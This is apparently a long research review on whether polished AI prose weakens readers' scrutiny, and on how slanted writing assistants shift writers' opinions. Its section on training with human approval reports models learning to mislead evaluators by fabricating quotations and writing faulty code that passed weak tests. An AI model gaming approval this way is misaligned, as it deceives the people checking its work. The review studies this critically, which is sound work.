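If easy reading makes people less critical, difficult reading might have the opposite effect. Alter and colleagues reported this in 2007, after giving 40 Princeton students the three original problems of the Cognitive Reflection Test, including the bat-and-ball problem. Students who read the problems in a normal font solved 1.90 on average, while those who read them in a hard-to-read font solved 2.45. Alter's team thought the second group had taken the difficulty of reading as a sign that the problems were hard, and so had thought harder.

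*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, for a total of 7,367 people. People averaged 1.43 correct answers with the normal font and 1.42 with the difficult one. The 95% confidence interval for the difficult font's effect ran from 0.06 fewer correct answers to 0.05 more, which rules out any benefit worth having. None of the 16 later experiments found a significant improvement. People with high cognitive ability didn't benefit either, although Alter and two co-authors had suggested they would.

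The original result came entirely from one problem, about machines that make widgets. Sixteen of the 20 students given the difficult font solved it, compared with four of the 20 given the normal font. In another sample, of 300 Princeton students, half solved it, so the group with the normal font had probably done unusually badly by chance.

Alter's team had also reported that a difficult font helped people with logic problems. Collins (2025), in *The study that just won't die*, says that result failed to replicate in Many Labs 2, a large replication project. Collins quotes a 2025 *Harvard Business Review* article that nevertheless recommends a harder-to-read font for AI transcripts so that people will find more of the errors.

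A difficult font slows people down a little. Meyer and colleagues report typical times of 53 seconds with it and 50 without it, but people may have spent the extra three seconds making out the letters. This is another reason to be wary of reading time as a measure of scrutiny.

A meta-analysis of 25 articles found that difficult fonts had no effect on recall, according to *Recognition of Studied Words in Perceptual Disfluent Sans Forgetica Font*. Meyer and colleagues had still thought in 2015, before that meta-analysis, that such fonts might help memory. In *Demotivated, but still attentive*, people read a long scientific article in fonts of varying difficulty. The harder fonts made them less motivated but didn't change how much they understood or how often their minds wandered. Printing AI drafts in a hard-to-read font would therefore probably annoy reviewers without making them more careful.

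These failures don't undermine the finding that people are slightly more inclined to believe a legible statement. People can treat ease of reading as a weak sign of truth even if hard-to-read text doesn't make them reason better.

### Long explanations and confident phrases

With language models, researchers can reword a whole explanation without changing the answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) did this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, in experiments where 301 people estimated how likely a model's answers were to be right. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) are now old and got 37% to 50% of the chosen questions wrong.

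In one set of experiments, people saw an answer with a long explanation (typically about 100 words), a short one (about 30) or none. The model also wrote that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer. The model had chosen the answer before writing the explanation, so the extra words did not affect whether the answer was right.

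Steyvers and colleagues tested whether long explanations help people notice wrong answers, which could happen because longer text gives them more to find fault with. They measured how often a person is more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one when one of each is picked at random. Guessing would score 50%. People scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with no explanation, which isn't a reliable difference. The probabilities that the models assigned internally to their own answers scored between 75% and 78%, so these probabilities contained useful information about the models' mistakes that readers couldn't get from the prose.

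A longer explanation usually contains more reasons as well as more words, so length isn't the same as polish. A reader might sensibly think that an answer supported by more reasons is more likely to be right. The experiment shows that this assumption was unreliable with these models, but it doesn't show that good writing misled people.

Expressions of doubt had a strong effect. People were much less confident in answers that began with "I am not sure". *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) gives a more detailed picture of how people respond to such phrases:

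| How the answer began | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People relied more on answers introduced with "I would answer it's", which expresses no particular confidence, than on answers introduced with "I'm pretty sure it's". They may hear "pretty sure" as admitting some doubt and treat an answer without such a phrase as fairly confident. If so, a model that deletes "Some studies suggest" from a writer's sentence makes readers more likely to rely on the claim, even if it adds nothing in its place.

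People are right to respond to these phrases if the phrases match how often the model is correct. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of better-matched wording by keeping only the ratings in which the model's wording had matched its internal confidence. In those ratings, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But they were no more accurate when they answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, because they didn't know enough to replace an answer they doubted. Honest hedging in a draft would similarly be most useful to a reviewer who can look up the doubtful claims.

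### Training on human approval

Developers commonly train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the second one scores highly. If the people judging can't spot certain kinds of errors, this training may teach the model to make them.

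Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by having people evaluate a model's outputs from before and after RLHF. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the model had correctly answered a question about a long passage, which they could consult. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run tests on it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

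| Task and what the training rewarded | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions; arguments that earlier evaluators would find convincing | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions; answers that users of a public chatbot site would prefer | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming; passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their outputs more often overall. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for correct outputs, it misled people far less when it was wrong.

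The evaluators didn't put in less effort after the training. They used the full three minutes on passage questions both before and after it. On programs they spent slightly longer afterwards (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. In terms of Lijo's model, the programming result suggests that errors had become harder to find, not that the evaluators expected fewer of them. The passage result is less clear, because the three-minute limit would have stopped evaluators from checking for longer even if they had wanted to.

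Some of the changes resemble polish. Before the training, the model sometimes began its argument for a wrong answer by defending one choice and ended by defending the other, which evaluators noticed. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and the evidence it invented was more convincing. In one case, it made up quotations full of economic statistics about scientific publishing, and an evaluator gave the statistics as a reason for agreeing.

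But the programs became harder to read. They contained fewer separate, clearly named parts, so evaluators couldn't follow the logic and had to rely on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. The model had become better at getting approval, which it could do by writing clearly or by other means.

The models were small even for 2024, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current ones. The incentive remains wherever developers reward models for the approval of people who can't reliably tell what is right.

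### Two experiments from 2026

*Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) reports an experiment in which 81 people rated fluent texts, some true and some containing a model's fabrications. The false texts averaged 6.28 and the true ones 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants evidently had trouble telling them apart. But this comparison can't show that fluency caused the trouble, since participants might have believed the same falsehoods in clumsy prose.

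Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, studied how much people think they have understood. Their 85 participants, mostly students, used a chatbot based on Llama 4 Maverick to learn about an academic concept and to solve a puzzle about weighing coins. One group used a standard chatbot that gave a single comprehensive answer. The other three groups each used a different version, which asked them to explain the idea back, presented opposing arguments, or gave hints.

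On the concept task, people with the standard chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5 but scored 1.90 out of 3 when a researcher graded their answers. People who had to explain the idea back rated their understanding lower, at 4.32, but scored higher, at 2.36. The standard group had the lowest scores on both tasks. But the differences in scores on the concept task could be due to chance, and on the puzzle only the group with hints did reliably better than the standard group.

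The most likely explanation for this result is that people who used the standard chatbot learned less because they did less. It gave longer answers and required less of them, and only the other three chatbots offered summaries and quizzes. The result doesn't show that fluent prose reduced learning, because all four chatbots used the same model and presumably wrote fluently. A reader of a finished draft is in a similar position to the standard chatbot's users, and if she feels that she has understood the text, she may see no reason to reread it.

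### Whether polish is still a sign of care

*The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) proposes an explanation for why people accept AI text. It starts from the theory that people constantly check what others tell them for reasons to doubt it, such as hesitation, inconsistency or a selfish motive, and accept it if they find none.

Someone who writes fluently about a difficult subject has usually had to learn something about it. A language model writes just as fluently when it is wrong. Maynard calls fluency, helpfulness and the apparent lack of a motive "honest non-signals", because the model really has these qualities but they don't carry the information they would in a person.

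Maynard addresses the objection that people already ignore signals anyone can produce, such as a seller's claim that a product is the best. Maynard replies that readers can see how easy the seller's claim is to make and why the seller makes it, whereas a model's answer looks as if it took effort, responds to the particular question and comes from something with no evident stake in being believed.

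Maynard acknowledges that nobody has tested the hypothesis directly. He cites an experiment with nearly 77,000 people in which, by his account, messages from language models changed attitudes more than human-written messages did. But those messages may have persuaded people through ordinary argument, which wouldn't show that readers had become less vigilant. He also cites evidence that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that flatters their views to a correct one. This is closer to his claim, but it doesn't separate the effect of good writing from that of flattery.

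The existing experiments fit some parts of the theory better than others. Maynard expects explicit warnings to make people more vigilant, but he also cites an experiment in which people still treated fluent statements as truer after a warning. He speculates that sophisticated users might be more vulnerable because they use AI more and trust their own ability to catch its mistakes. Shaw and Nave found that people who scored higher on an intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers, which suggests the opposite. The test Maynard proposes would be more informative than any of this evidence. Researchers would compare AI text with equally fluent human text, and would add hesitation to some of the AI text to see whether people believed it less.

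*Honest Non-Signals* (2026), a blog post about the argument, links to Maynard's account of writing the paper with AI. By his own reasoning, the paper's smooth prose is no evidence that he thought it through carefully, and readers have to judge it by its arguments.

#### When polish is a good guide

Trusting fluent text can be reasonable. Reber and Unkelbach use Bayes' theorem to show that if most of the statements people meet are true, a statement that feels easy to process because they have met it before is more likely to be true than false. The equivalent argument for prose is that people who write carefully also tend to be careful with facts.

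Research on scientific fraud gives some support to the idea that a paper's readability is evidence of its reliability. *Retractions Revisited* (2026) replicates the finding that fraudulent papers use more obscure language than genuine ones, possibly because their writers want to make them harder to assess. But people who make honest mistakes don't have that reason to be obscure, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary carelessness.

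Suppose residents write 1,000 proposals themselves, of which 700 are accurate (the numbers here are invented). Of the accurate proposals, 560 are well written, as are 90 of the 300 inaccurate ones. A well-written proposal then has an 86% chance of being accurate (560 out of 650), and a clumsy one has a 40% chance (140 out of 350). An official with limited time would do well to check the clumsy ones more carefully.

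Suppose a model polishes all 1,000 proposals without changing what they claim. Every proposal is now well written and 70% are accurate, so the writing no longer helps the official decide which to check. If she still assumes that 86% of well-written proposals are accurate, she will put the error rate at 14% when it is 30%. With the costs in Lijo's example, she would miss about 18 defective proposals per 1,000 instead of between eight and nine.

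She also no longer gets clumsy proposals, which she used to take as a warning. A more accurate model would make fewer errors, and might justify trusting the average draft even more than she used to trust a well-written one. But as long as the model writes its wrong drafts as well as its right ones, she can't use the quality of the writing to tell which are wrong.

#### Whether readers will adjust

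People can stop treating ease as a sign of truth if they learn that it isn't one. Unkelbach and Reber describe an experiment by Unkelbach in which participants first judged statements whose truth was known. For some participants, all the easy-to-read statements were false. When these participants then judged unfamiliar statements, they were more likely to believe the hard-to-read ones. They also applied the lesson to statements that were easy because they had been repeated. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) found that people were slower to unlearn the link between ease and truth when the training itself used repeated statements.

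This kind of learning depends on finding out which statements were false, and the official will rarely find out that a proposal misstated what a resident wanted.

Ease of reading may also have less influence once it becomes ordinary. Reber and Unkelbach report that people are especially likely to believe an easy statement when it follows several that were harder to read, because the ease then surprises them. If that applies to longer texts, polish would have less effect on an official who saw only polished drafts. It would have more effect while some residents use a model and others write their own proposals, because a polished draft would still stand out and she could not tell whether a careful resident or a model had polished it.

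## Experiments with writing assistants that favour one side

The polishing discussed so far changes only how a text reads. An opinionated assistant also changes what the text claims, and may do so while the writer is still working out what she thinks.

Early experiments on biased writing assistants used reviews. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos reported in *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing* (2018) that people's writing took on the sentiment of the phrases a predictive text system suggested. Jakesch and colleagues cite this and later work as evidence that a biased assistant may affect reviews of films or restaurants. But a diner knows whether she enjoyed her meal, so slanted suggestions may distort her review without changing her mind. Jakesch's team wanted to know what would happen with a public issue, on which the writer's opinion might be less settled.

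### Is social media good for society?

Researchers asked 1,506 Americans whether social media is good for society. Participants answered in at least five sentences, as a reply in a mock Reddit discussion. One group wrote alone. The other two used an assistant based on GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to explain why social media is good for society in one group and why it is bad in the other. Of the complete sentences the assistant suggested, 86% supported the intended side, compared with 62% of its suggestions for finishing a sentence the participant had begun.

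Separate judges then labelled each sentence in the posts. People who wrote alone argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. The positive assistant multiplied the odds that a sentence would call social media good by 2.04, which would raise 28% to about 44%. The critical assistant multiplied the odds of "bad" by 2.0, which would raise 38% to about 55%.

Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without help and took only 11.5% whole from the assistant. The rest were mixed, usually with the participant writing a few words and the assistant finishing the sentence. About a quarter of participants accepted no suggestions, while a tenth let the assistant write more than three-quarters of their post.

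Haste explains some of the effect. The assistant moved posts by 0.38 on a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good) when people finished in under 160 seconds, and by 0.20 when they took four to six minutes. Accepting suggestions also makes people finish sooner, which complicates the comparison. But five minutes is plenty of time to write five sentences, and people who took about that long still leaned towards the assistant's side.

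The writers' own opinions also shifted. In the survey after the task, 45% of people who had used the positive assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Averaged over all the answers, opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the positive assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. The posts themselves shifted by about 0.5 standard deviations, so judging the writers' opinions by their posts would have overestimated the change.

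Few participants noticed the slant. Among those who agreed with the assistant, 10% said its suggestions weren't balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. More than half of those who disagreed still called the suggestions balanced. Only about a fifth of them thought the assistant had influenced their argument, compared with a third of those who agreed with it. They may not have been careless, since each person saw only one assistant's suggestions, and a handful of sensible points about cyberbullying doesn't look biased unless the reader asks what else the assistant could have suggested.

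### What the experiment couldn't rule out

Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for people's opinions before the task because they feared that people would stick to their first answer. Random assignment to groups of about 500 makes it unlikely that the groups' opinions differed much at the start. But without a first answer from each person, nobody can tell whether the assistant changed the minds of people who disagreed with it or mostly strengthened the opinions of people who already leaned towards its view.

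As a substitute, the researchers asked people at the end what they had thought before the discussion. The assistant shifted these answers too, by 0.14 standard deviations. Apparently some people had revised their memory of their earlier opinion along with the opinion itself. This makes comparisons between people who agreed and disagreed with the assistant less reliable, since people who accepted many suggestions may have come to believe they had always agreed with them.

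Participants might also have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Jakesch and colleagues doubt this, because only about 14% guessed that the study might concern the assistant's effect on opinions, and most didn't notice the slant. But someone who has just written a post praising social media may say a few minutes later that it is good for society to avoid contradicting herself. She could do that without guessing anything about the study, and she might give a different answer the following week.

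### Opinions measured weeks in advance

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, addresses the missing first answer and reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes how both experiments worked.

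In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. One group wrote alone, and another received autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. A third group had no autocomplete but read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. Afterwards, the people with autocomplete were nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than the people who wrote alone. Autocomplete also had a stronger effect than the list.

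For the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running GPT-4, leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view," and the assistant added that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. The opinions of people who wrote with the assistant shifted towards its side, while those of people who wrote alone didn't change.

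This deals with the missing baseline, and because the slant varied in direction, a general drift to the left or right can't explain the result. People still answered the final survey soon after writing, though, so they may have been trying to stay consistent with what they had just written.

About three-quarters of the people with the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. Williams-Ceci and her co-authors therefore expected a warning about the bias to help, as similar warnings had helped against misinformation. They warned some participants before the task and others straight afterwards, but neither group shifted less than people who received no warning. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, as saying that "nothing helped", though the experiment could have missed a reduction too small to detect.

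Skitka's flight experiments help explain why the warning failed. Students who had learned about automation errors followed fewer wrong instructions, but they missed just as many events that the automation didn't announce. Similarly, a warned writer can reject a weak argument, but the warning doesn't supply the arguments that a one-sided assistant leaves out.

Four of this paper's six authors also wrote the 2023 paper, so the two are less independent than papers from separate laboratories would be. A replication by other researchers would add more than a study of another topic by the same group.

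### People who accepted no suggestions

The most quoted finding from these experiments is that opinions shifted even among people who used none of the AI's words in their essays. Dolan puts this group at roughly 30% of those who had the assistant. If the finding is right, seeing the suggestions would be enough to shift someone's opinion. But Williams-Ceci said that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions", which could mean only that the average shifted with those people counted in it.

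Even if the people who accepted no suggestions did end up closer to the AI's side than the people who wrote alone, this would be weak evidence that the suggestions had moved them. The researchers randomly assigned people to have the assistant, but participants saw what it offered before deciding whether to accept anything, so those who refused may have differed from the rest from the start.

An invented example shows how comparing people who accept no suggestions with people who write alone could mislead. Of 200 people who write with an assistant that favours testing, 100 support testing and would answer 4 on the five-point scale, and 100 oppose it and would answer 2. The assistant changes nobody's mind. Supporters often ignore it because they have plenty of arguments of their own, so the 60 people who accept nothing consist of 45 supporters and 15 opponents. Their average is 3.5. A comparison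 group that wrote alone, with equal numbers of supporters and opponents, averages 3. The assistant appears to have shifted the opinions of people who ignored it by half a point, but the difference arises only because more supporters than opponents ignored it.

The bias could equally run the other way if opponents were the ones who refused suggestions. Measuring opinions in advance helps because researchers can then see how much each person's opinion changed, but people who refuse suggestions may also change their opinions more or less easily than others. A cleaner test would randomly assign some writers to an assistant whose suggestions they could see but not insert.

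### Judging only what the assistant offers

Bhat and colleagues interviewed 19 people about their writing process just after they had written about social media with a slanted assistant. Writers usually start by searching their memory for something to say. Here, a suggestion appeared whenever participants paused for a second or two, often before they had finished a thought, and they started considering whether they agreed with it. "I'm not in my head thinking," one participant recalled. "I'm reading." The researchers call this reactive writing.

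Interviewees accepted suggestions mainly because they agreed with them, but for several people it was enough that a sentence didn't contradict what they had planned to say. One had intended to write more about the benefits of social media but accepted criticisms of it because "they weren't wrong". Another noticed that the text was no longer neutral but was comfortable with that, knowing that any sentence could still be removed. Most interviewees felt in full control, although they had no say in which ideas the assistant offered them to accept or reject.

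One participant took the suggestions' vocabulary and sentence structure as signs that someone knowledgeable had researched the subject, and after about four sentences began accepting suggestions without reading them to the end. Maynard worries that people will take polished writing as a sign of care, as this participant did, though a single interview can't show how common this is.

Three of the 19 people found the assistant a nuisance. One of them disagreed with its positive claims about social media and wrote rebuttals to them. The rebuttals expressed the writer's own opinion, but their topics still came from the assistant.

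Bhat and colleagues then analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment, so these aren't a new sample. They sorted the suggestions and essays into 20 topics. When people saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that it appeared in their essay were 3.97 times as high as when they saw none, or 1.65 times as high counting only text they had typed themselves.

These ratios probably overstate the assistant's influence. It continued whatever the writer had typed, so someone who began a sentence about loneliness would tend to see suggestions about loneliness. Comparing randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the essays people wrote with it, a larger share than in the essays people wrote alone.

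Writers took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner, in roughly 250 seconds instead of 269. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds, and Bhat and colleagues estimate that people spent at least 37 of those seconds evaluating them. So the writers did scrutinize the suggestions, but one sentence at a time. If the resident from the budget example had written her proposal this way, she could have considered a sentence about volunteers, found nothing wrong with it and kept it without asking who should run the room.

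### Why opinions might shift

The simplest explanation is that the suggestions convinced writers with new arguments, but this is probably only part of the explanation, because reading the arguments in a list was less persuasive than seeing them in autocomplete. The suggestions did give some writers new ideas. One of Bhat's interviewees said that misinformation and hate speech wouldn't have come to mind without the assistant.

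Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the assistant works partly by leading people to put biased views into their own writing. The comparison with the list doesn't quite establish that, because people can skim a list, whereas suggestions arrive one at a time and fit the sentence they are writing. Interaction also makes AI more persuasive when people don't write any of its arguments themselves. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), talking with a chatbot shifted opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message from the same model. An early version of the Williams-Ceci paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, made the more modest claim that new information doesn't fully explain the influence, which the evidence supports better.

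Three other explanations start with the effect of writing on the writer. One is cognitive dissonance, in which she feels uncomfortable about having written something she doesn't quite believe and adjusts her opinion to match. This explanation fits the interviews poorly, because people mostly accepted sentences they agreed with and so had little to feel uncomfortable about. Williams-Ceci describes the adjustment as conscious, which is also hard to reconcile with how few people thought the assistant had influenced them.

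According to self-perception theory, people who are unsure of their opinions infer them from their own actions, including what they have just written. This requires no discomfort or awareness. It would also explain why Jakesch's participants misremembered their earlier opinions, since people who infer an opinion from their own post have no reason to think it is new. If the theory is right, shifts should be larger among people who started with weak opinions and among those who used more of the assistant's text. Jakesch and colleagues do report a stronger influence on people who accepted suggestions often, but because participants chose whether to accept them, this doesn't show that accepting more suggestions caused the larger shift.

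The last explanation is biased scanning. The suggestions bring one side's reasons to mind, and those reasons are still the easiest to recall when the survey asks for an opinion. This explanation fits the interviews best. One participant became persuaded that social media had more disadvantages than advantages and "started thinking less about the pros". It can also explain why topics spread into text people typed themselves, and why people who accepted no suggestions shifted, if they did. It would also explain why the warnings failed, because knowing that an assistant is biased doesn't bring the other side's reasons to mind.

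Opinions may shift because of which reasons come to mind (biased scanning) or because people infer their opinions from their essays (self-perception). These explanations are hard to separate, because a writer who has one side's reasons in mind will also write a one-sided essay. Asking people to list points for the other side after they write, but before the survey, should reduce the shift more if biased scanning is the cause, because the list would change which reasons come to mind but not the essay.

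Jakesch and colleagues also considered whether people had gone along with the assistant out of something like politeness. Most participants thought it was knowledgeable, but their comments gave no sign that they felt obliged to agree with it.

### Comparison with chatbots that set out to persuade

An opinionated writing assistant argues for a position without telling the user. Other experiments have instructed chatbots to argue for a position in conversation, and their results give a rough basis for judging whether the shifts in opinion from co-writing are large.

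In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), nearly 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after talking with one of 19 models. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders, including champion debaters. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), 1,523 Americans discussed policy proposals with a model for three minutes each and then chose a side.

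| Experiment | What people did | Average shift towards the AI's side |
|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | Wrote with the positive assistant | 10 percentage points more people said "good" |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues, first experiment | Wrote with autocomplete | Nearly 0.5 on a scale from 1 to 5 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Read a 200-word message | About 7 points out of 100 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Talked with a leading commercial model | 9 to 12 points out of 100 |
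| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Talked with a newer model | About 13 points out of 100 |
| Aldahoul and colleagues | Talked with a model told to argue one side | 10.6 percentage points more than with a model given no side |

Nearly half a point out of four is about 12% of the scale, so co-writing seems to persuade people about as well as a chatbot that argues its case. This is surprising because the suggestions were only about 24 words long and nobody presented them as arguments. Short messages can be effective: in the 2026 experiments, an AI limited to replies of about 50 words at human typing speed shifted opinions by roughly ten points. But in both sets of chatbot experiments, more factual claims were associated with more persuasion, and a 24-word suggestion has room for very few.

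The comparison is rough, however. People use five-point and hundred-point scales differently, and opinions about standardized testing may be easier to change than opinions about other issues. The chatbot experiments also covered far more political questions, with 707 in the 2025 paper. A fair comparison would randomly assign people to write with an assistant or argue with a chatbot about the same question, and none of these experiments did that.

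The champion debaters moved people by 8.3 points, less than the AI did. Using a writing assistant instead of a chatbot may matter more for whether people consent to being persuaded than for how far their views move. Someone who talks with a debater, human or not, can see that the other party wants to change her mind. A writing assistant puts the argument in her own essay, and most people in these experiments did not notice an attempt to persuade them.

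### How long the shifts last, and what milder slants do

Nobody knows whether the opinion shifts from co-writing last. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured opinions only shortly after the task, and Jakesch and colleagues thought the shifts they had caused were probably temporary. The closest evidence comes from the 2025 chatbot experiments, where 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained a month later. Shifts from co-writing could fade faster if co-writing works by making some reasons temporarily easier to recall. But people use writing assistants every day, and another session might renew a shift before it fades.

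These experiments also used deliberately strong slants. Most assistants have no hidden instruction to argue for one side, but they aren't neutral. Aldahoul and colleagues compared three models before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and all three gave more left-leaning answers to political survey questions afterwards.

The same paper contains the most informative null result. For each topic, the researchers picked the models whose survey answers leaned furthest left and right, and had some participants discuss a proposal with these models, which were not told to take a side. These conversations had no detectable effect. The odds ratio for moving towards the model's side was 0.98, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.17, which excludes the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

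A model that leans left on a survey can still set out both sides when someone asks it about gun control, and in a separate test most of the models' replies to political questions were neutral. This is reassuring about chatbots, but it may not apply to writing assistants, because an autocomplete suggestion has less room to present both sides. If the writer has typed "Standardized tests are", for example, the assistant has to finish that sentence.

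There is some evidence that unplanned slants affect what people write. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) reports an experiment in which 118 people in India and the United States wrote about their own cultures, with and without an ordinary assistant. The Indian participants wrote in a more Western style when they had its suggestions. The experiment did not measure their opinions, so it leaves open whether an unplanned slant can also change what people think.

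The resident is in that situation, since no one told the city's model to favour volunteers. The slant might show up in her proposal without changing her opinion, as Aldahoul's null result would suggest. Or it might shift her opinion as the slants in these experiments did, but more weakly. If the city then asked her about volunteers, her answer would reflect its own model's influence as well as her view.

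## Experiments in which people edit and approve a finished draft

A writer using autocomplete judges one sentence at a time, but the resident gets a complete proposal after typing a single line and has to decide whether it needs changing. Röttger and colleagues studied such decisions in five experiments between June 2025 and June 2026, with 2,939 writers and nearly 20,000 readers, all in the UK.

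### Writers who approved drafts of their own opinions

In the main study, 1,501 writers each responded to three political propositions, such as that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory for everyone eligible. For each proposition, the writer rated her agreement from 0 to 100, listed her reasons as bullet points, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from only her rating, only her bullet points or only her paragraph. The researchers told her to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected her opinion. She then chose which of the two paragraphs she would rather use to explain her opinion to someone.

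Writers edited the AI's paragraph 23% of the time, usually lightly. The typical edited paragraph scored 0.96 for similarity to the AI's version, where 1 means identical. Writers preferred the AI's paragraph in 63% of cases and their own in 16%, and had no preference in the rest.

Another 10,017 people then rated the paragraphs without knowing who had written them or that AI might be involved. Röttger and colleagues compared each writer's own paragraph with the AI's paragraph as the writer had edited it, leaving out cases in which the writer preferred their own. The AI changed all 29 of the raters' impressions that they measured. They also asked the writers how acceptable they would find various changes of this kind.

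| How the text or its writer seemed | Change with AI, in points out of 100 | How acceptable writers found such a change, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| More informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| More relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| More extreme in political opinion | +4.5 | 35.0 |

Readers also saw the writers as more confident (+7.8), more optimistic (+9.6), less angry (−3.7), better educated and richer. All three models changed readers' impressions by about the same amount, so switching to another company's product wouldn't have helped much.

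The AI made the biggest difference to people who had sounded unsure. Writers whose own paragraphs ranked near the bottom for confidence gained about 18 points, while those near the top gained fewer than three. If the city's model has the same effect, officials will find it harder to tell residents who feel strongly about the computer room from those who only think it might be nice.

### Satisfaction or weak scrutiny

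Writers may have edited so little because they liked what they read. They had just thought the question through, and they mostly considered the issues fairly important. Of those who preferred the AI's paragraph, 52% said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. Their own paragraph was already finished, so they weren't merely saving effort. Many people hold a view they struggle to put into words, and they may recognize it when someone else expresses it well.

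But the 52% covers only people who preferred the AI's paragraph, so it amounts to about a third of all cases. The writers also picked this reason from a list after making their choice, so some may have been justifying a preference for better prose.

The results for different inputs suggest that writers didn't check the drafts very carefully. A rating alone doesn't give the model the writer's reasons. Across 20 of the impressions, the AI's paragraphs differed from the writers' own by an average of 10.5 points when the model had only the rating, and by 4.8 points when it had rewritten the full paragraph. Yet writers edited fewer than 30% of the drafts whatever the model had received. If they had been correcting differences from their own views, they should have found far more to correct in the drafts based only on a rating. Some may have been happy to adopt reasons they hadn't thought of, like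 the people in Bhat's interviews who kept any suggestion they didn't disagree with.

Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of the writers with the writers' answers to the same questions about themselves, and found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate. This is the best evidence in the study that writers approved drafts that misrepresented them. Comparing the AI draft with the writer's own paragraph can't show this by itself, because she may write more timidly than she feels, in which case a bolder draft would be more accurate.

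This doesn't prove that the writers were careless, though. The 4.5-point increase in extremity is an average over thousands of paragraphs, each rated by about ten people. A writer who reads one paragraph once may be unable to detect a change that small, even if she tries hard. In terms of Lijo's model, errors like this take so long to find that a few extra minutes of checking might achieve little.

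### Warnings and milder drafts

Röttger and colleagues next ran a study of 669 writers in which some saw one of three pop-up warnings about what AI tends to do to a text, for example that it makes political opinions seem more extreme. These writers had to acknowledge the warning before editing and again before choosing a paragraph. Writers who saw no warning edited 23.1% of the drafts and preferred the AI's version 57.8% of the time. None of the warnings reliably changed either figure.

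The researchers go a little too far in concluding that ignorance is unlikely to explain why people prefer AI writing. The warning described a general tendency and didn't point to any sentence in the draft, so a writer could believe it and still see nothing wrong with her own paragraph. Each warning also went to fewer than 200 people, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

In another study, with 769 writers, the researchers tried to make the drafts themselves less extreme. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position reduced the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. They then tried reranking, in which the model writes several candidate paragraphs and the system picks one. They trained a model on the ratings from the main study to predict how extreme each candidate would seem to readers. Another model used the writer's bullet points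 to predict how extreme her own paragraph would seem. The system chose the candidate whose predicted extremity was closest to that of her own paragraph, and it penalized exaggerating her view more than toning it down.

Reranking reduced the exaggeration by 54.6%, to 3.4 points. But writers preferred the reranked paragraphs to their own only 48.8% of the time, compared with 58.9% for ordinary AI paragraphs. Reranking also removed about a quarter of the AI's boost to how clear and confident the writers seemed. Readers who find a writer confident also tend to find her extreme, so it is hard to reduce one impression without reducing the other.

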